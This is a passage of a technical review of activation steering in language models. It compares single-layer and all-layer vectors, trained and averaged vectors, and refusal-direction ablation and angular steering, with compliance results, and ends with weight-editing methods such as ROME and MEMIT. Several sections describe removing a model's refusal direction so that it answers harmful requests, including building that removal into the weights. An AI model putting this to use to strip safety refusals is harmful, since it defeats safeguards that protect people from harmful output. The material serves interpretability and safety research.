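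A loss on the output alone can have many solutions. Suppose three layers carry additions forward unchanged, and the output is right when the additions sum to (1, 2). The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1) reach that total, but so do (0, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 2), or (5, −3), (−4, 5) and (0, 0). All three sets give the same loss. If the loss also compares the stream after each addition with the targets (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), only the first set is a solution. The meaning of each layer's vector therefore depends partly on the loss.

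In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) use "joint training" in a different sense. They train a vector's direction and strength together at a single layer, so there is no need to search for a strength afterwards.

### Copying the effect of a prompt

*Steer Like the LLM*, by Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte of Nokia Bell Labs, gives the most detailed comparison of using trained vectors to steer one layer and to steer every layer. Because a written instruction often steers a model better than a vector does, they train vectors to copy the instruction's effect on the activations.

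To measure that effect, they have the model answer a question with an added instruction, such as to be sycophantic, then run the same answer through the model again without the instruction. At each layer and answer token, the difference between the two residual streams is the accumulated effect of the instruction.

To measure the local effect, they pass the stream from the run with the instruction through layer l, but replace the activations at the instruction's tokens with unsteered ones. The resulting change in the layer's output is the instruction's direct effect on layer l. This is narrower than the local effect g_l in earlier sections, which also includes the layer's response to differences that earlier layers wrote.

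The narrower definition avoids double counting. If the steered stream already matches the instructed one when it enters layer l, the layer responds to the accumulated difference without further steering, so adding the local effect supplies only what is missing. Repeating this at every layer would reproduce the whole instructed run. A single-layer vector has to insert the accumulated effect in one step, and it can't reproduce anything that later layers take from the instruction.

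Heyman and Vandeputte tested two forms of steering, each at one layer and at all layers. The constant form adds the same vector at every token:

h becomes h + αz_l

The other form lets the strength vary with the activation:

h becomes h + α ReLU(w_l·h + b_l) z_l

They added the second form because an instruction's effect varies greatly across tokens. The effect was strong at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn sycophantic, and almost absent at many other tokens. It also varied across layers, and in some layers the instruction had almost no direct effect except at the first few tokens of the question.

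They trained the vectors with two losses. The likelihood loss is lower when the vectors make the instructed answer more probable without the instruction. The activation-matching loss is the mean squared error between the steered stream and the instructed one. For the all-layer versions, they summed this error over all layers and fitted all the vectors together. For the single-layer versions, they summed it over the chosen layer and every later one. They also tested ordinary difference-in-means vectors at one layer.

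### One layer or all of them

The first benchmark covered three personas: evil, sycophantic and hallucinating. For each persona, the model answered 20 questions ten times under each of five instructions, which gave 1,000 answers. Heyman and Vandeputte then dropped the answers that a judge model rated as incoherent or lacking the trait, so the vectors were trained to reproduce only the effects of successful prompting. They tested the vectors on 20 new questions.

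More steering strengthens a trait but makes the text less coherent, so the table compares the methods at equal coherence. Each method's strength was tuned until its answers were as coherent as those from prompting. The table shows the average trait score at that strength, out of 100, for constant vectors.

| Model | One layer, difference-in-means | One layer, likelihood | One layer, activation matching | All layers, likelihood | All layers, activation matching | Prompting |
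|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.9 | 42.9 | 57.4 | 85.6 | 95.8 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 44.0 | 50.1 | 85.9 | 91.3 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 51.8 | 48.8 | 73.6 | 83.6 | 71.6 |

With activation matching, steering all layers beat steering one by 35 to 41 points, and it beat prompting in two of the three models. The gap between one layer and all layers shrinks when the text is allowed to be less coherent. At a coherence of 80 out of 100, steering one layer scored 79.3 in the smaller Llama, 89.0 in the larger one and 71.6 in Qwen, while steering all layers scored 98.9, 98.9 and 96.1. So steering one layer can often produce the trait, but it makes the text less coherent than steering all layers does.

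The setup of the comparison slightly favours the all-layer version. For two of the models, the single layer was the one earlier researchers had found best for difference-in-means vectors, and it may not be the best for trained vectors. The all-layer version also has one vector per layer, so in the larger Llama it has 32 times as many parameters to train.

Heyman and Vandeputte did not test one vector shared across layers, so their results show what steering many layers can do, but not how much worse a shared vector would perform. The other trained comparisons in this section also lack a shared version. In the early GPT-2 test that Subramani recalls, one vector was trained to act at every layer, but it was compared with steering one layer, not with separate vectors for each layer.

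The second benchmark, IFEval, tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, such as avoiding commas or answering in JSON. A program checks the results. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed with vectors trained on the likelihood loss.

| Model | No steering | One layer, constant | All layers, constant | One layer, strength varies by token | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
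| Phi-3-mini | 11.9 | 11.6 | 61.9 | 62.8 | 72.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 | 10.7 | 36.9 | 54.9 | 66.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 19.0 | 69.2 | 62.7 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 66.1 | 85.7 |

A constant vector at one layer did almost nothing in three of the four models, though all methods used a fixed strength of 1 here, and a higher strength might have worked better. Constant vectors at all layers worked far better, but in three models a single layer worked better still when the strength could vary by token. Steering many layers may therefore help partly by making up for a strength that is the same at every token. Layers after an early addition can respond to it differently at each token, and Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model redistributes the effect to the right tokens this way. On the persona benchmark, varying the strength by token helped a lot at one layer but made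 little consistent difference at all layers.

Activation matching with constant vectors at all layers scored only 13.4% to 37.0% on IFEval. For several kinds of instruction, training barely reduced the matching error, which suggests that one direction per layer cannot reproduce the instruction's effect on the activations. The likelihood loss doesn't require the vectors to reproduce that effect, because they may produce the right output in another way.

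The third benchmark, AxBench, has 500 concepts for each of two Gemma 2 models and gives each answer a combined score from 0 to 2 for concept, fluency and relevance. Using constant vectors with activation matching at all layers instead of one raised the score from 0.311 to 0.783 in the 2-billion-parameter model and from 0.903 to 1.053 in the 9-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, the concept score rose from 0.350 to 1.016, but relevance fell from 1.782 to 1.281. In the larger model, both improved.

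Steering all layers is less reliable in Kunda and colleagues' *First-Order Steering* (October 2026), which had mixed results across three models, as the first section described. They fine-tuned small additions to the weights, called LoRA adapters, for each writing habit, rather than training vectors directly. They then calculated how the stream at each layer would start to change if they turned the adapter up from zero, and averaged this change over many prompts to get a steering vector. In the all-layer version, they trained the adapters at different layers together.

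The drop on Mistral came mostly from analogies. Steering all layers instead of one lowered their use from 16.6% to 0.3%, while sophisticated language fell from 47.5% to 41.2% and bullet points stayed about the same. On Qwen, all three habits became more common, and analogies rose from 42.2% to 66.0%.

Kunda and colleagues also measured how widely the steering was spread over the layers. If p_l is layer l's share of the vectors' total squared length, the effective number of layers is

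1 / Σ_l p_l²

This equals K when K layers have vectors of equal length and the rest have none. The average was 7.4 for Qwen, 11.1 for Mistral and 20.3 for Gemma. Qwen, with the most concentrated vectors, gained most from steering all layers. But Gemma, with the least concentrated, gained slightly, while Mistral, in between, did worse. Three models are too few to show whether concentration is related to the gain from steering all layers.

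### Vectors and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores for its own answers, usually by changing its weights. Cai and colleagues recovered most of the same improvement by training per-layer vectors to make a student model imitate a teacher trained with reinforcement learning. When they used other kinds of teacher, the vectors did substantially worse, and in some settings performance collapsed. They argue that imitating a teacher that behaves very differently from the student requires corrections that depend on the input, which a constant vector can't supply.

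Constant vectors also worked badly near the output. When Cai and colleagues trained a vector at one layer at a time, those at low and middle layers did well, while those near the end stopped improving early. The gradients were about as large at both depths, so a weak training signal was not the cause. Letting the strength vary by token improved the result at all four late layers they tested, but adding the same number of parameters without letting the strength vary did not. This fits the IFEval results, since few layers remain after a late vector to turn a constant push into different changes for different tokens.

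In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train vectors in an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They froze the model's weights and started all the vectors at zero. The trained vectors achieved 104.6% of the gain from weight-based reinforcement learning in rendering text in pictures, and 103.6% of the gain in predicted human preference. They had about 0.29 million parameters, compared with 18.8 million for the weight changes. Meral and colleagues also note that Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors in language models with a reward for correct mathematics, and matched or nearly matched full reinforcement learning.

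A few vectors can therefore be enough when the model can already do most of the task. But when Meral and colleagues fitted vectors to image models that had learned to draw a new fictional person, the vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, while an input-dependent adapter of the same size recovered 81% to 91%.

### Different vectors with similar effects

Heyman and Vandeputte compared the vectors that different methods learned for sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B. Vectors from different all-layer methods had low cosine similarity to one another, even at layers where both methods closely reproduced the activations from prompting. The all-layer vectors were also nearly orthogonal to the single-layer vectors at the same layer. Vectors from different single-layer methods were more similar to one another.

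They attribute this to joint optimization. Errors at later layers also shape an early layer's vector, so that vector doesn't reflect only the instruction's effect at its own layer. A single-layer vector has to produce the whole effect, while a set of vectors at all layers can divide it in many ways. The weighting of the losses may matter too, because activation matching covers every layer but an instruction has a larger effect in later ones, so errors there probably contribute more to the total.

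In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared learned vectors with averaged ones and found the same thing. They steered Qwen3-4B to write scientific abstracts in the style of a given author. For the averaged vectors, they took the mean activations on three of the author's abstracts and subtracted the means on neutral abstracts that the model had written about the same papers. For the learned vectors, they trained a network that takes the three abstracts as input and outputs a vector for each of the model's 36 layers.

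At layers 18 to 20, the mean cosine between the averaged and learned vectors was between −0.03 and −0.05, about as expected for unrelated directions. Yet a classifier recognized the intended author in 34.5% of abstracts with averaged vectors and 35.0% with learned ones, a difference of one abstract out of 203.

Both effects were small, which limits what we can conclude from their match. The classifier recognized 31.0% of abstracts written with no information about the author, because people write about their own topics, and 53.2% of the authors' real abstracts. Each kind of vector raised recognition by less than a fifth of the difference. Popp and colleagues also did not test whether the learned vectors captured a particular author or just made the text more like human writing in general. The two vectors might be orthogonal because they do different things that happen to help the classifier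 equally.

The difference was clearest when Popp and colleagues steered all 36 layers. Averaged vectors, which had worked at layers 18 to 20, dropped to 2.5%, while learned vectors scored 35.0%. They suggest that the effects of the averaged vectors accumulated, since each one moved the residual stream by about a third of its length. They used the same strength for 36 layers as for three, so much of the drop may simply come from steering too strongly overall. Joint training avoids this problem because it sets the length of each vector with the others in place. Even so, learned vectors produced less attractive text at all layers than at three. A judge model preferred the generated abstract to the author's own in 89.6% of cases for all layers and 97.5% for three.

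Meral and colleagues compared averaging and training more directly in the image generator. They averaged the changes that reinforcement learning had made to the activations, working through the model in order with the earlier averages already added. For text rendering, these averages recovered 21.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning, while vectors trained to match the tuned model's output recovered 94.4%. The part of the trained vectors at right angles to the averages kept 96% of the trained vectors' gain. For human preference, the averages pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short, and lengthening them closed most of the gap.

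### Does one layer's vector mean anything by itself?

These results make it risky to treat a jointly trained vector as the model's direction for a concept at that layer. Cai and colleagues tested how many alternatives there are. After training one set of vectors, they trained a second set in which each vector had to be orthogonal to the first set's vector at the same layer, and they continued until they had eight sets. On a science benchmark, the first set alone scored 67.5% and the eighth still scored 62.0%, so several different directions at the same layer can work well.

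Low similarity can also make two solutions look more different than they are. Meral and colleagues trained one set of vectors starting from zero and another starting from the averages. The two sets improved text rendering by nearly the same amount, but their cosine was only 0.33. The second set had stayed close to its starting point, with a cosine of 0.97 to the averages. The change that training made to it had a cosine of 0.90 with the first set. Both runs had therefore found nearly the same useful change, but the second set also contained a large component whose removal would have done little to reduce the training loss. The vectors of Heyman and Vandeputte and those of Popp and colleagues could contain similar components, but neither study separated them out.

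The vectors aren't arbitrary, however. In the image generator, random vectors of the same lengths made the pictures much worse. Cai and colleagues also got similar vectors when they changed how the teacher had learned or which model's text they trained on. Across six pairs of science topics, the more similar the vectors for two topics were, the more training on one improved performance on the other. A straight line accounted for 91% of the variation. So a trained set can carry information about a task. But the similarity was an average over all the steered layers, so it doesn't show what the vector at any one layer does.

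A vector may even do harm when used without the others it was trained with. The image generator runs once with the prompt and once without it at each step, and Meral and colleagues trained separate vectors for the two runs. The vectors for the run without a prompt lowered both rewards when used alone, although the full set raised them. Vectors at different layers could depend on one another in the same way. To learn what an instruction does at one layer, Heyman and Vandeputte recommend replacing its effect at that layer only and letting the instruction act normally everywhere else.

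For the same reason, different directions at different layers of a jointly trained set don't show that the model needs different directions. The losses in these studies never rewarded agreement between layers, so training could settle on vectors that disagree even if a shared one would have worked. To a first approximation, adding one vector v at every layer changes the score for a behaviour by

(Σ_l J_lᵀ w)·v

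where w is again the direction at the end of the model that produces the behaviour. Some shared vector can therefore raise the score unless the best directions for the different layers cancel out exactly. It may have to be longer than separate vectors would be, though, and so do more damage to the text. Adding a shared vector to Heyman and Vandeputte's persona test, which holds coherence equal, would measure that cost.

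## What happens when one direction is compared with a separate one for each layer?

One small experiment has compared the two directly, using refusal in a single model. Removing one shared direction changed the model's behaviour as much as removing a separate direction at each layer, and by a finer measure the shared direction may have had the larger effect. Other studies tested a shared direction but not separate ones. In many models, removing the same direction at every layer is enough to change a behaviour, but in some it works poorly.

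### One direction for refusal

Chat models learn to decline harmful requests, and they usually do so with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", which makes refusal easy to measure. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

For each model, the researchers computed difference-in-means vectors at every layer from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then used separate validation prompts to choose one vector. When they ablated its direction at every layer, the models refused far fewer of 100 new harmful requests. When they added the vector to the models' activations on harmless requests, the models refused those too. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

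Arditi and colleagues added the vector only at the layer it came from, so only their ablation experiment tests sharing one direction across layers. The best source layer ranged from about a quarter of the way through Llama-2 70B to more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B.

Ablating the refusal direction at every layer did little general damage. Arditi and colleagues also subtracted the vector at its source layer alone, which reduced refusals about as much. They then measured how well each altered model predicted the unaltered model's answers to harmless requests. Averaged over the 13 models, the prediction loss was 0.19 without intervention, 0.21 with ablation at every layer and 0.50 with subtraction at one layer. They attribute the difference to harmless activations already having a low component along the refusal direction, so ablation moves them little, while subtraction pushes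 them far outside their normal range.

Arditi and colleagues did not test a separate direction for each layer, so their results show that one shared direction can work but not that it works better. Their validation step also favoured a shared direction, because they chose the candidate that did best when ablated at every layer.

### Shared and separate directions in the same model

In July 2026, a replication on the forum LessWrong added the missing comparison. It used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and computed directions from 297 harmful requests that the model refused and 297 harmless ones. Its author ablated each layer's direction on its own, found that layer 12's had the strongest effect, and used it as the shared direction. The table shows the results on 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark.

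| Directions removed | Requests not refused | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction, at all layers | 97 | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own, at all layers | 97 | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own, at all layers except 12 | 98 | −0.96 |

The counts can't show which method is stronger because both methods effectively reached the maximum score. A list of phrases determined what counted as a refusal, and the few answers it still flagged were false alarms, such as a compliant answer containing the word "illegally". The author concludes that both the shared direction and the full set of separate ones succeeded on all 100 requests. The tie shows that both methods were strong enough for these requests, but not that they are equally strong. Even with 100 successes out of 100, the true failure rate could be almost 4%.

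The refusal score has no such ceiling. It appears to follow a measure that Arditi and colleagues defined:

score = log(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the total probability that the model gives, at the start of its answer, to tokens that typically begin a refusal. A score of −3.67 corresponds to a probability of 2.5%, and −0.98 to 27%. The replication always used the model's most likely next token, so even with a total probability of 27%, a refusal token would usually not be chosen. The two methods could therefore differ in score and still produce the same number of refusals. If the replication had sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the separate directions might have left more refusals.

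The gap in scores is only weak evidence that the shared direction was stronger. The score depends on the first token alone, and the "I" of "I cannot" can also begin a helpful answer. When the author added the refusal vector to harmless requests, one answer scored 8.04, which implies near-certain refusal, but it was the opening line of a story. It began "As he rummaged", and presumably scored so high because "As" also begins "As an AI". The replication also covered only one model, gave no margin of error for the scores and had no random-direction control. Layer 12's direction had also been selected as the best in a comparison of layers, while the separate version had to use every layer's direction, good or bad.

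The last row of the table shows that removing a direction at layer 12 is unnecessary when the other 31 layers each have theirs removed. The author concluded from this that refusal is spread redundantly over the layers. But if the neighbouring layers have nearly the same direction as layer 12, ablating them removes much the same signal, so the model need not store refusal in many separate places.

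A harder test could show a difference between the two methods. Arditi and colleagues ran such a test with a version of their ablation built into the weights. Llama-2 7B, with a default system prompt telling it to avoid harmful content, gave harmful answers to only 22.6% of requests, so separate directions would have had plenty of room to do better or worse.

### When one direction works poorly

Another forum study from 2026 covered seven models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its author generated 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with similar wording, so that the difference between them would reflect intent more than topic. The author then removed one direction at a time and had a language model judge how far the answers to 100 other harmful requests complied. The table gives the result for the best single direction in each model. The author described how well the layers'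 directions agreed for three of the models but not for the other four.

| Model | Compliance | Agreement between layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96% | Not described |
| Qwen-1.8B | 90% | High from about layer 14 |
| Gemma 2B | 90% | Not described |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | High in middle and late layers |
| Phi-3-mini | 39% | Not described |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21% | High only between nearby layers |
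| Llama-3.2-3B | 15% | Not described |

The results from the three models for which agreement between layers was described are consistent with one direction working well when the layers' separate directions are similar and badly when they aren't, but three models are too few to establish this. Agreement also didn't identify the best source layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most effective directions came from around layers 8 to 11, although the directions were still closely aligned at the end of the model.

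In Llama-3.2-1B, the author also combined the directions from layers 7 to 10 into a four-dimensional subspace and removed all of it. Compliance rose from 21% to 36%. Every layer lost the same four dimensions, so the subspace was still shared. The author never gave each layer its own direction, although this model would have been a good one to test that on. There was also no control that removed four random directions, so some of the increase could come from disturbing the model more.

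Other results for the same models make this account less certain. *Selective Steering* tests single-direction ablation as a baseline on 104 harmful requests and reports the share that led to answers a classifier judged harmful. That share was 54.8% for Llama-3.2-1B, 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B and 32.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the forum study, by contrast, the 8-billion-parameter model was by far the easiest of the three to change. The differences may therefore depend as much on the chosen direction, the requests and the judge as on how each model represents refusal.

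Using a separate direction for each layer may also have a disadvantage in Llama-3.2-1B, where some of the directions barely work. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering with the refusal direction at four early layers raised the probability of compliance by at most 1.5 percentage points. Directions from later layers separated harmful from harmless prompts better and had larger effects. Across the eight layers tested, the correlation between separation and steering effect was 0.945.

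*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) also found differences between models when it removed increasing numbers of directions from a limited band of layers. Removing one direction was enough to suppress refusal in Gemma. In Qwen, the refusal rate was still 92% with one direction removed, but it was 54% with three, 24% with five and 1% with twenty. In Llama, it fell from 97% to 85% with one and to 10% with twenty. Removing twenty random directions from Llama left the rate at 87%, so general damage to the model explains little of the drop.

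The Llama results were also uneven, with refusals at 80% after removing three directions but 92% after removing five. With twenty directions, widening the band of layers reduced refusals to zero. The number of directions needed therefore depends partly on how many layers the intervention covers. Arditi and colleagues got a large effect from one direction in both of their Llama-3 models, but they removed it at every layer.

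### Behaviours other than refusal

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) tested a shared direction on a different behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B responded with a clarifying question to 42 of 100 mildly awkward requests, such as a request to write a message with an unkind premise. Jalal-Kamali used half of the requests to compute a difference-in-means direction at layer 40, removed it at all 80 layers, and tested the model on the other half. He then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

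| Direction removed | Clarifying questions, first test | Clarifying questions, second test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Layer 40's direction | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| A random direction | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

The random direction changed the wording of most answers (42 of 50 in the first test and 44 of 50 in the second) but had almost no effect on the number of clarifying questions. The drop in clarifying questions with layer 40's direction is therefore hard to attribute to general disturbance.

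This experiment would be better than the refusal replication for comparing shared and separate directions. The behaviour became less common without disappearing, so a better method could still reduce it further. Jalal-Kamali chose layer 40 because it was in the middle of the range where a classifier could best predict the behaviour, and because it left half of the network to respond to steering. The choice didn't come from trying ablation with every layer's direction, so the result is less likely to reflect a lucky choice of layer. But the experiment didn't test separate directions, so it can't show whether some clarifying questions remained because the direction changed between layers.

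Jalal-Kamali also measured how much the direction depended on the data by comparing the directions computed from each half of the data. The difference-in-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, while those from a ridge-regularized method, which penalizes large weights, had a similarity of only 0.29. Yet both methods separated new examples about equally well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ridge directions scored 0.96 and 0.91, and the difference-in-means directions scored 0.89 and 0.96. A method can therefore separate new examples well even if its direction changes substantially with the data.

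The cosine of 0.82 also gives a rough estimate of the noise. If both halves have equal and independent errors, each direction has a cosine of about √0.82, or 0.91, with the direction that unlimited data would give. The corresponding figure for the ridge method is 0.54. So two layers' directions estimated from different sets of prompts could have a cosine of 0.82 even if the underlying direction had not changed.

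*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) applies the same kind of ablation to capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer it had given. As a control, the paper repeats the ablation in a model whose candidate direction had failed validation. If removing that direction had also changed the behaviour, the ablation would probably have been disrupting the model generally. A comparison of shared and separate directions needs this control for both methods, because removing a different direction at each layer can take more out of the residual stream than removing the same one at every layer.

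### Moving a vector to another layer

Experiments with added vectors also suggest that directions can work at layers other than the one they came from. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed difference-in-means vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. In one test, they took the vectors from layer 13 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and added them at other layers, one layer at a time.

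The vectors still worked, and at some earlier layers their effect was larger than at layer 13. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Panickssery and colleagues concluded that the direction is a general representation of the behaviour and isn't specific to one layer.

The larger effect at earlier layers could arise even if the direction fits them no better. Panickssery and colleagues used the same multiplier at every layer, so the added vector was probably larger relative to the residual stream at early layers, where the stream's norm is smaller. Adding the vector earlier also lets it affect more layers.

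When each layer's own vector was tested separately, the effects were largest at layer 13 and its neighbours. But those vectors kept their natural lengths, so comparing them with the layer 13 vector applied at other layers doesn't separate the effect of direction from the effect of length. Rescaling the layer 13 vector to the length of each layer's own vector would show how much the direction itself matters.

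The steep drop around layer 17 probably has another cause besides a mismatch in direction. Vectors from nearby layers were more alike than vectors from distant ones, and in the second half of the model the similarity fell more slowly with distance. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information for further processing. If so, a later layer's own vector wouldn't help much either, which fits their finding that layers around 13 worked best.

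They steered only one layer at a time, so the results don't show what happens when the same vector accumulates over many layers. Kunda and colleagues added vectors at all layers but didn't test a single shared vector. For an additive counterpart of the refusal replication, one would compare adding the same vector at every layer with adding a separate vector at each, tuning the strength of each version.

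### The same plane at every layer

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations instead of adding a vector or removing a direction. They use one plane for all layers, with two perpendicular unit vectors b_1 and b_2 as its axes. If p is the part of an activation h that lies in the plane, steering to angle θ gives

h − p + |p| (cos θ b_1 + sin θ b_2)

For example, if p is (3, 4) and θ is zero, the result in the plane is (5, 0). The length stays at 5, but the direction changes to b_1. For any given θ, every layer's activation points the same way within the plane, so each setting amounts to one shared direction. The rotation applies to the normalized copy that attention or the MLP takes as input, so it doesn't build up directly in the residual stream as repeated additions do.

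Vu and Nguyen compute a difference-in-means direction before each attention and MLP block and use the one with the highest average similarity to the others as b_1. This selects the most typical direction, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose the most effective one. The second axis, b_2, comes from the main way in which the directions vary between blocks. The plane can therefore represent part of the drift between layers, as a shared basis of two directions would. But the method uses the same angle everywhere, so the target direction can't follow that drift.

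They use a fixed plane partly because earlier work suggests that feature directions don't depend on the layer. They also found that the directions in Qwen2.5-7B were very similar across the layers where refusal was strong. They mention that different layers could use different directions, but don't report testing this.

In six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, changing the angle moved behaviour gradually between refusal and compliance. Steering in a random plane had little or no effect in five of them. But the plain method often made the two 3-billion-parameter models incoherent, which Vu and Nguyen attribute to other features that overlap with the plane. They got more stable text from an adaptive version that rotates only activations with a positive component along b_1.

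*Selective Steering* builds a shared plane in the same way but uses it at fewer layers, only those where the average harmful and harmless activations lie on opposite sides of zero along b_1. For each choice of layers, the table gives the percentage of answers that a classifier judged harmful. The plane and angle are the same throughout.

| Layers rotated | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 2 9B |
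|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| First half | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Second half | 3.8 | 0.0 | 24.0 |
| All layers | 30.8 | 54.8 | 27.9 |
| Selected layers | 74.0 | 84.6 | 68.3 |

These results compare places to use a shared plane and don't test whether sharing one is better than using separate planes. They also favour the selected layers, because the comparison used the angle that worked best for them. With its own best angle, Vu and Nguyen's adaptive method reached 39.4%, 70.2% and 67.3% when applied at all layers. Selecting layers was then still much better in the smallest model, but only one point better in Gemma.

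Counting refusal phrases would have hidden the difference between the last two rows. The refusal rate was at most 1% in all three models, whether the rotation covered all layers or only the selected ones. Rotating all layers often produced broken text, which contains no refusal phrases but doesn't answer the request. Another classifier, PolyGuard, rated at least 98% of the all-layer answers harmful, apparently because it classifies broken text as unsafe. The phrase count in the Llama-3.1-8B replication has the same weakness, so it can't show whether shared and separate directions left the text equally coherent.

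*Selective Steering* attributes part of its advantage to preserving the length of activations, and includes a proof that Vu and Nguyen's formula doesn't. The proof is mistaken. It shows that the formula can change an activation when θ is zero, but the length stays the same, as in the example with (3, 4) and (5, 0). The difference is that Vu and Nguyen rotate activations *to* an angle, while *Selective Steering* rotates them *by* an angle. In a test with the same layers and the same value of θ, Vu and Nguyen's formula scored at most 2.9%, compared with 68% to 85% for *Selective Steering*'s. Since θ means something different in each formula, that test doesn't isolate the effect of length.

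The rule for selecting layers might also exclude some where a separate direction would work. Vu and Nguyen found that in Qwen2.5-7B, harmful and harmless activations lay on opposite sides of zero along each layer's own direction. A layer could therefore fail the test with the shared direction but pass it with its own. Vu and Nguyen also steered emotions, so shared and separate directions could be compared on emotions instead of refusal.

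## What changes when the weights of several layers are edited?

Some of the steering methods described so far can be reproduced exactly by editing the weights, which makes the change permanent. Researchers who edit facts in language models have also tested whether several layers should share one target or each have its own, which steering researchers mostly haven't done. Separate targets did better in most of these experiments, including on rephrased questions, but the methods also differed in other ways.

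### From activations to weights

Suppose a matrix W writes the vector y = Wx to the residual stream. Replacing W with

W′ = W − u uᵀW

makes it write y − (y·u)u instead, which is what directional ablation would leave of y. If someone does this to the token embeddings, to every attention and MLP output matrix and to any output biases, nothing in the model can write along u. The stream then never has a component along u, just as if someone had ablated it at every layer. Arditi and colleagues built their refusal ablation into the weights in this way.

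Editing the weights matches ablating the activations exactly only when the layers share one direction. Suppose layer 3 writes a component of 2 along u_5, the direction chosen for layer 5. Ablating u_5 at layer 5 removes that component, but projecting u_5 out of layer 5's matrices leaves it in place, because the skip connection carries layer 3's output past those matrices and has no weights to edit.

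Addition is simpler. Adding αv to an MLP's output bias adds αv to the stream at every token, which is the same as a constant steering vector at that layer. This works whether the layers share a vector or not. (Llama models have no such bias, so one would have to add it.)

Most weight edits change matrices, and their effect depends on the input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* works out how far activation edits can imitate them. In most current models the MLP's output is W_d m, where

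m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h

Here φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. To first order, a small shift in h and small changes to W_g and W_u affect the output through the same terms. Changing W_d adds another term, (ΔW_d)m, which shifting the MLP's input does not produce. Shifting the MLP's output can produce it, but m differs from token to token, so a constant vector can match the term only on average.

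Using constant vectors reduced accuracy moderately. In the paper, small adapters were trained to compute a shift from the current activation, and the shift was added at every layer after the skip connection had rejoined the MLP's output. With these adapters, average accuracy on six benchmarks was within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning. With one constant vector per layer, the gap was 1.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the model.

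Even input-dependent shifts can't reproduce every weight edit. For example, suppose a layer outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. Inputs of 2 and −2 give 4 and −2. Tripling F by editing the weights gives 8 and −2, while a linear activation edit that doubles the layer's whole output gives 8 and −4. The weight edit can't change x, which comes through the skip connection, and the activation edit has to change x and F(x) together. The paper proves that combining the two kinds of edit allows almost any mixture of x and F(x), which neither kind allows alone.

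### Writing a fact into one layer or several

Factual editing changes what a model outputs about a subject. For example, an edited model might complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". The main methods treat an MLP's output matrix as a memory. The matrix's input at the last token of the subject's name is a key, k, and its output is the value stored under that key.

ROME, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022, edits this matrix at one layer. For another input k′, the edit changes the output by

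ΔW k′ = s(k′) r

The edit writes the vector r scaled by s(k′), which equals 1 when k′ is the edited key and is meant to be small for other subjects. The edit is therefore a steering vector whose strength depends on the key.

Several months after ROME, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same objective under different constraints. ROME requires the edited key to produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT only minimizes the squared error, which lets it store thousands of facts in one calculation.

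MEMIT starts at the last of the chosen layers, L. For each fact, it uses gradient descent to find a target z, a value of the stream at layer L that makes the model give the new answer. The shortfall is z − h_L, where h_L is the current stream. Beginning with the earliest layer, MEMIT then asks each layer l to write

r_l = (z − h_L) / (L − l + 1)

The denominator is the number of layers still to edit, including the current one. After changing a layer's weights, MEMIT runs the model again and measures the new shortfall before editing the next layer.

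Suppose there are three layers and the stream at the last one is 12 units short of its target. The first layer has to supply 12/3 = 4. If all of that reaches the last layer, the shortfall drops to 8, so the second layer supplies 8/2 = 4 and the third supplies the remaining 4.

If each layer supplies only half of what it should, the first contributes 2 units, leaving 10. The second should supply 10/2 = 5 but contributes 2.5, leaving 7.5. The third should supply all 7.5 but contributes 3.75. The remaining shortfall is 3.75 units, 31% of the original, and the last layer has contributed the most.

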